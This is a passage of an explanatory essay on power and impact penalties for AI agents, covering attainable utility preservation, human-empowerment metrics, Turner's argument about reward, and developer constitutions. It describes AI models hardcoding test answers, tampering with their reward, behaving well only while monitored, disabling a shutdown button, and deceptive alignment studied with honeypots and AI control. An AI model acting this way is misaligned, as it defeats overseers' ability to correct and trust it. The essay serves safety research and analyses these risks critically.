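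A third theorem is more encouraging. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences can help if the agent doesn't optimise too hard, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the agent starts from a random choice among the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or people's actual preferences. Its reward is its score on a flawed goal minus a penalty for moving away from that starting point. However few bits of information about preferences the designers provide, some combination of goal and penalty strength gives a better result than the best policy chosen in ignorance. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

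So a restraint can help even if it contains no information about what people actually prefer, but this one limits optimisation instead of power. It resembles the quantilizers that Shah preferred to formula 5, and Demski also thought mild optimisation more promising than impact measures. The theorem shows only that a suitable setting exists. Designers would still have to find it, and the improvement might be tiny. An agent that stays close to an ignorant policy may also be unable to do the work people want superhuman AI for.

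### Language models as a source of values

In 2019, critics tended to assume that designers would have to write down human concepts or infer them from behaviour. Designers can now use language models, which have learned these concepts from an enormous amount of human writing.

This weakens Filan's objection considerably. A language model can describe the hospital ward in terms of patients and ventilators without the designers having to list them, and it can identify that an invisible gas matters while the positions of harmless air molecules don't. Vaniver had wondered about training a system to judge how different two situations are, rather than which is better. Language models can already make such judgments, and the overseers that Overman and Bayati tested apply the same ability to ethical concerns.

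Language models also make the information bound seem less of an obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. With T and B as above, the bound would reach that size only at an attainability of about one in 700 billion. Most of the model's bits have nothing to do with human values, and a lower bound doesn't show how many bits would be enough. But designers no longer have to supply all the necessary information by hand.

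Relying on a model's judgement has two problems. A superhuman agent would have a reason to look for plans that the model mistakenly rates as harmless. Filan's other point also applies here, because if the model understands what matters to people, designers could use it to choose the agent's goal and drop the penalty. The best answer is probably that recognising a disaster is easier than ranking every possible future, so a model may be good enough for a penalty before it is good enough for a goal. This would meet Krakovna's standard but not Turner's, because designers who are confused about ethics would depend on whatever values the model had picked up.

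### Measuring people's power directly

Another possibility is to reward an agent for increasing human power. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham introduced this idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and a year later *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a revised version from a list of axioms.

Their robot doesn't try to guess what anybody actually wants. For each goal that a person might have, it estimates C, the probability that the person would attain the goal, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is then

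I = log₂ Σ C²

Someone who can choose with certainty among four outcomes has 2 bits of power, but someone who can attain each of them only half the time has none. This is because 1/2 squared is 1/4, four times 1/4 is 1, and log₂ 1 is 0. Squaring C favours outcomes that people can rely on, and designers can choose a different exponent.

In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a person from part of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to help by fetching a key, unlocking the door and moving out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. But the grid held only one person, so the experiment didn't test what the robot would do when people's interests conflict.

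Designers bring human values back into the method when they decide which goals to include. If every arrangement of air molecules counted as a possible goal, the measure would have the same problem as random-reward AUP. Heitzig and Potham propose basing the set of goals on what language models have learned about what people generally want.

Designers also have to decide how to add people up. The formula for the power of a whole population is

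P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose three people each have a choice between two things. With ξ = 1, the robot can raise P by taking away one person's choice if this gives each of the others more than four options. With ξ = 3, no gain to others could justify taking away that choice unless at least eight other people benefited. Mathematics can't determine which ξ is right, and Heitzig and Potham call such parameters normative.

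Each additional person also lowers P, because they add a term to the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula. If everybody has equal power and ξ is 1, doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit, as much as halving everyone's options. An agent that could influence how many people are born would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer births. This can't happen in their examples, where the population is fixed, but they acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause trouble on a large scale.

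Considering only the agent's own user doesn't avoid these questions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) models an assistant that serves one user in a space shared with a bystander, and finds that helping the user can reduce the bystander's power even in a very simple setting.

Human power can also conflict with human control. Heitzig and Potham find that in most cases their robot would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also expect it might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people become more powerful too. Designers who think it is a problem could add a power penalty, but they would then have to decide how much extra power the robot may gain for a given gain in people's power.

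## Why early proponents moved to other work

By the end of 2022, Turner, Krakovna and Armstrong had all moved on from impact measures, though none of them had proved that the idea couldn't work. Some of their reasons were flaws in the method, while others were competition between developers or how AI was turning out. Turner also regretted how he had chosen his research, but his regrets are little evidence of whether a power penalty could work.

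### Turner's loss of confidence

Doubts about the practical value of Turner's work began early. In 2019 Oliver Habryka, who was assessing grants, recommended funding Turner even though he thought Turner's topic was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Habryka endorsed how Turner worked and relied on other researchers who were more enthusiastic about the topic. His comments prompted Turner to ask for reasons for pessimism.

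In 2020 Turner wrote that he wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote about alignment, had listed four things they might be good for: keeping an AI cautious while it learns what people want, making experiments safer, limiting AI systems built for a particular task, and "deconfusion", which means understanding a topic well enough to stop talking nonsense about it. Deconfusion was the use that excited Turner. For example, some people argued that AI wouldn't seize power because chimpanzees don't try to, while others argued that it would because intelligent animals gather resources and thrive. Turner thought the power-seeking theorems let both sides drop the animal comparisons and discuss what follows from particular assumptions about an AI's goals.

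He also agreed with sceptics that nobody had a good account of how impact measures would work for very advanced AI. He said he might change direction after his doctorate, in about two years.

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner added that a penalty doesn't deal with inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on. If the system learns to pursue something else, a penalty in the objective may not restrain it. For this problem, Hubinger had suggested using AUP to check whether a training method helps some goals much more than others. Turner also doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about safe AI. He expected very few objectives to lead to an acceptable outcome, and didn't think people are well described as maximising an objective.

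In 2022, looking back on his doctorate, Alex Turner called attainable utility preservation (AUP) "pointless" for aligning advanced AI. He still thought it was cool that an agent could behave cautiously in a complicated world just by preserving its ability to pursue a single randomly generated objective.

Turner also wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much sooner. He had stayed partly because the problems were familiar and had clear boundaries, and because he enjoyed proving theorems. He regretted worrying too much about looking clever and being hard to criticise.

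By then Turner was working with Quintin Pope on a new theory of how people and AI systems acquire values. As he became more hopeful about it, he lost hope in AUP and several other methods, although the theory didn't seem to include any specific objection to them. He suspected he had clung to the idea that they might work because he'd had no better reason for hope.

So the word "pointless" is weak evidence against power penalties. The flaws that Shah, Armstrong and other readers found in the formulas are much stronger evidence, and most were public by 2021.

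### Reward is not the optimization target

Turner's work with Pope also led him to a deeper objection. In 2022 he argued that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that a trained agent doesn't generally try to get reward.

In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened any interest in the button, so the robot has no particular reason to want someone to press it. Similarly, many people know that a drug would be extremely rewarding and still don't want to take it.

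Turner has since added a note to one of his essays on AUP warning that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the agent's goal.

This matters for power penalties because formulas 1 to 5 describe an agent that maximises its task reward minus the penalty, and an agent trained on that reward may not try to maximise it. Suppose an office agent earns 1 for finishing a job after asking for access to some files. It could earn 1.2 by giving itself administrator rights and finishing sooner, but a power penalty of 0.5 reduces this to 0.7. Training will make the agent more likely to ask. But it may have learned to avoid gaining power, or only to avoid the menu that grants administrator rights, or to behave well when a monitoring program is running. These tendencies earn the same reward in training but could lead to very different behaviour afterwards.

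Training also can't discourage something the agent never tries. If an agent attempts a certain kind of takeover once in a million tasks on average, and trains on 100,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it never incurs the penalty for it. Designers are unlikely to want a superhuman agent to attempt takeovers more often just so that training can penalize them.

Turner's argument also weakens some objections to AUP. Armstrong's subagent is a danger mainly if the agent searches for the plan with the highest penalised reward, and an agent with only learned habits might not search for one. But designers would also lose the benefit of Turner's proof that V* is a ceiling on penalised reward, because they can't use a limit on the best plan's reward to predict which plan a trained agent will follow.

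Turner limited the objection to a common family of training methods that make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. PPO, which he and his colleagues used in SafeLife, belongs to this family. The planning agents in the gridworlds instead calculated the penalty each time they chose an action. The method that Overman and Bayati tested does the same. In these systems the penalty affects the choice directly, so it doesn't matter whether the agent has learned to avoid it.

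### Agents that might pursue reward after all

Other researchers thought Turner had found a real mistake but overstated his conclusion. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, is one of the usual exceptions to Turner's thesis, because it searches through moves before choosing one. People also plan ahead when a decision is important, and very capable AI agents will presumably do the same.

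When an agent stops learning may also matter. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent acts only on what it has already learned once its training has ended, while feedback continues to shape an agent that keeps learning. A power penalty could therefore still affect the habits of a continually learning agent long after its release.

One critic considered Turner's thesis harmful and thought that language models had already refuted it. These models sometimes cheat on tasks, for instance by writing a program containing the expected answers to its tests instead of solving the problem. Turner replied that such cheating exploits a badly specified task and doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

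Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Before reward-based training begins, language models have already learned what reward is and been trained on text saying that clever AI systems pursue it. If a model already produces thoughts about pursuing reward, training can strengthen them. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task.

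A power penalty has a problem whether or not the agent wants reward. If it does, it has a motive to look for loopholes such as the subagent. If it doesn't, the penalty's effect depends on what the agent happens to learn from it, which we can't predict from the formula.

A third possibility is more favourable to the penalty. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* discusses the risk that rewarding AI systems for long-term results in the world will favour those that gather resources and power. Its author had earlier put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20 to 25%. The systems favoured this way needn't have reward as a goal. A penalty would still help to the extent that it stopped training from favouring systems that gained power, though designers would have to measure those gains during training.

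### Language models and a smaller role for AUP

By October 2024 Turner had another reason to think his early work had missed its target. He had expected advanced AI to take longer to develop, and to involve a lot of robotics and agents that learned by competing in simulated games. Instead, AI learned from language and picked up many human concepts in the process.

This made the example of a robot that breaks a vase to save time seem dated to him. A robot controlled by a language model that understood its owner wanted a clean room would be unlikely to take the request so literally that it smashed things to finish sooner. It might still break a vase because it failed to predict the result of its actions, but AUP wouldn't necessarily prevent that, since the penalty relies on the same predictions.

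Turner did suggest a more modest use for AUP. Designers could add a component to a language model that estimates how well the model could achieve various goals, then use AUP to train the model to check with a person before doing anything that would change those estimates a lot. He added that just asking the model to check might be enough.

The factory owner in the earlier example could then approve the repair and refuse the expansion, which no value of λ could achieve. But the choice of measure would still matter. With formula 5, the agent would have as much reason to ask about picking up a coffee cup as about buying another factory, and people who receive too many requests tend to stop reading them.

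Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because AI was moving quickly and partly because he was tired of arguing online. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that people would take his ideas more seriously if he used them to do something new. Turner then developed ways of controlling language models by changing their internal activity, and later joined Google DeepMind.

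### Krakovna's defence of research on power

Krakovna, who had also moved on from impact measures, replied to Turner's reflections in 2022. She agreed that the measures weren't very useful for alignment, apart from deconfusion, but gave no new argument against them. Her technical objections dated from the debates of 2020.

Krakovna asked Turner why he wished he had given up research on power-seeking sooner. He asked her to imagine someone saying, years later, that alignment might not have been solved without his work on the topic, which sounded unlikely to him. Krakovna found it plausible, because other researchers might use his theory to build systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits.

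Krakovna also found the theory useful for persuading people. She had often recommended Turner's paper to DeepMind colleagues who worked on reinforcement learning, because a formal paper at a major conference impressed them more than an informal argument. She hoped that convincing such people that alignment is difficult would make it easier to agree not to build dangerous systems.

Turner became less comfortable with this use of the paper. He objected to Krakovna's summary of it in one of her talks, and she apologised for her careless phrasing. By 2024 he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people about trained systems.

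Krakovna meanwhile tried to narrow the gap between the theorems and trained agents. She considered the goals that would fit an agent's behaviour in training, and argued that we can often predict power-seeking in a new situation even when we can't predict exactly what the agent will do there. Her argument assumes that the agent has learned a goal. She granted that this was a strong assumption, and didn't intend the result to apply to language models.

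Victoria Krakovna is still worried about power-seeking by misaligned AI. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she calls it the danger that concerns her most and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%.

Victoria Krakovna has changed her approach. MATS's profile of her lists side effects and power-seeking incentives among her past topics. She now studies deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from such an AI. Her work includes honeypots, staged situations that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave. These can reveal a tendency to misbehave that remains after training, whatever its cause, so they address a problem that a penalty formula leaves unsolved.

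### Armstrong's return to human values

Armstrong's change was less of a break, since he worked on human values and low impact at the same time. In his 2018 *Why we need a theory of human values*, he had already argued that practical methods for finding out what people want would not be enough.

Methods for learning what people value include watching what they choose, asking them, and looking at what they regret. Armstrong compares these methods to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Temperature, wind speed and air pressure always change together there, so any one of them is enough to tell which kind of day it is. In a town with more varied weather, they don't always change together. A powerful AI would probably take people into unfamiliar situations, and we'd want it to, since a world without extreme poverty would be unfamiliar too. If people's choices,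 statements and regrets then conflicted, the AI would need some theory of what values are to decide between them.

Armstrong later applied a similar argument to low impact. He argued that an AI must have some impact to be useful, and that which impacts are large or dangerous depends on human values. Shah agreed, but thought this was a weak conclusion, because any superintelligent AI will contain some information about human values. Even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a great deal of it.

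Armstrong had in mind a harder case, in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and that both will lead the world into situations it has never faced. It is unclear what would count as low impact in that case. One reader suggested that the AI should do nothing whenever every option looks problematic, and send its supervisors the information they need to decide. Another warned that an AI searching for plans that meet a list of written criteria will find some that violate criteria nobody wrote down.

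By 2022 Armstrong was working at a company called Aligned AI on what he calls concept extrapolation, which means extending an AI's concepts sensibly when its picture of the world changes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives the example of an AI rewarded for pictures of happy people. Every picture in its training shows either a smiling face with the word "happy" or an unsmiling face with the word "sad". The AI then learns to change the words. It now matters whether the reward was for the smiles or the text, which always matched in training. Armstrong wants the AI to notice this ambiguity and propose both interpretations.

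He sees this as the centre of alignment, because nobody has defined safety or human flourishing precisely enough to cover every future an AI might bring about. He also cites a historical success, the path from the statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

Armstrong doesn't claim the method is sure to work. He can easily construct small examples where it fails because there are too many ways to extend a concept and a wrong choice does too much harm. But he expects progress on extending values to make other approaches easier, including low impact. This is a reason to work on values first, not an argument against ever using a penalty. But working on values first means giving up the hope that designers could make an agent safe while still confused about ethics.

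### Rivals who turn the penalty down

Turner's objection about competition, which he raised in 2020 and stressed again on the AXRP podcast, would apply even to a perfect penalty. Companies would know how to build powerful AI with a setting that limits its impact. An agent allowed more impact is worth more, so each company would be tempted to raise the limit a little further, and it would take only one company going too far to cause harm.

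If ten developers each independently have a 95% chance of choosing a safe setting, the chance that at least one chooses an unsafe one is about 40%. In practice, their choices wouldn't be independent, since a company that saw a rival succeed with a weaker penalty would have a reason to copy it.

Lowering λ cautiously also takes time. In the earlier example, the agent did acceptable work once λ was below 0.3, and the designers could rule out catastrophe as long as λ stayed above 0.1. A team that starts at 1,000 and halves λ once a month needs a year to get a useful agent. A team that divides λ by ten each month needs only four months, but it jumps from 1, where the agent may still be useless, to 0.1, where the designers can no longer rule out catastrophe.

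Barnett doubted that an agent with an impact penalty could compete with AI systems that had none. Developers might drop the penalty, and Turner expected this could be fatal if people were relying on low-impact agents to guide the world to a safer situation.

Almost any safety measure that takes extra time or reduces performance faces the same pressure, but the objection is especially serious for power penalties. The penalty works by stopping the agent from becoming more capable at its task, and that capability is often what the customer is paying for. Laws or agreements that bound every developer could reduce the pressure, though somebody would have to check the settings of other people's systems.

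### Many agents with a little power each

A penalty on one agent may also fail to prevent harm that many agents cause together. This was one of Turner's concerns in 2020. He accepted Christiano's point that the world might drift out of human control gradually, and couldn't see how limiting any single agent's impact would prevent this.

If 10,000 companies each used a separate AI agent and handed it another 1% of their decisions every month, people would no longer make any of those decisions after a little over eight years. This would happen even if no agent ever controlled more than one company or made a sudden grab for power.

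Formula 5 might not penalise an agent for gaining power that people hand to it. If a company is going to hand over the next batch of decisions anyway, the agent gains the same power whether it acts or does nothing, so the penalty is zero. The inaction baseline is meant to stop an agent from interfering with people's own choices, but here those choices create the danger.

A related problem is that people can use the results of safe work for something unsafe. A reader asked Turner whether the idea of low impact breaks down if a low-impact AI runs experiments and people then use the results to build a high-impact one. Turner thought it didn't, because the first AI hasn't reduced anybody's ability to get what they want by the time the experiments end, and people are responsible for what they build afterwards. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but the high-impact AI would be just as dangerous,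 so people would need some protection besides the penalty.

### Written principles about power

Leading developers now describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) presents a document that Anthropic uses in training and that gives reasons for most of its principles. Under this document, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current stage of AI development.

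In its constitution, Anthropic directly asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and forbids it to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how people acquire it, whether institutions such as courts and elections can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

OpenAI has approached the problem mainly by limiting the goals its models may have. In 2025 its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, prohibited them from pursuing self-preservation or gathering resources as ends in themselves. OpenAI (October 2026), in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Under the update, models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight.

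These principles concern what an AI is authorised to do and why, whereas a power penalty measures how much power it gains. An AI that understands them can treat repairing a machine differently from taking over, even if both would increase its power by the same fraction. Language models have also made it practical to use Shah's alternative of telling an AI to follow norms or do what its owner means.

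One drawback is that the principles aren't value-agnostic, since people disagree about which power is legitimate. They also don't give designers a number to calculate or a theorem about what the agent will do. Turner's point about training also applies, because a model trained on a principle may learn something narrower, such as how to sound as if it follows the principle. Both companies try to reduce this risk by teaching models reasons as well as rules. OpenAI expects more capable models to need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and is exploring ways to train them to understand why the principles matter.
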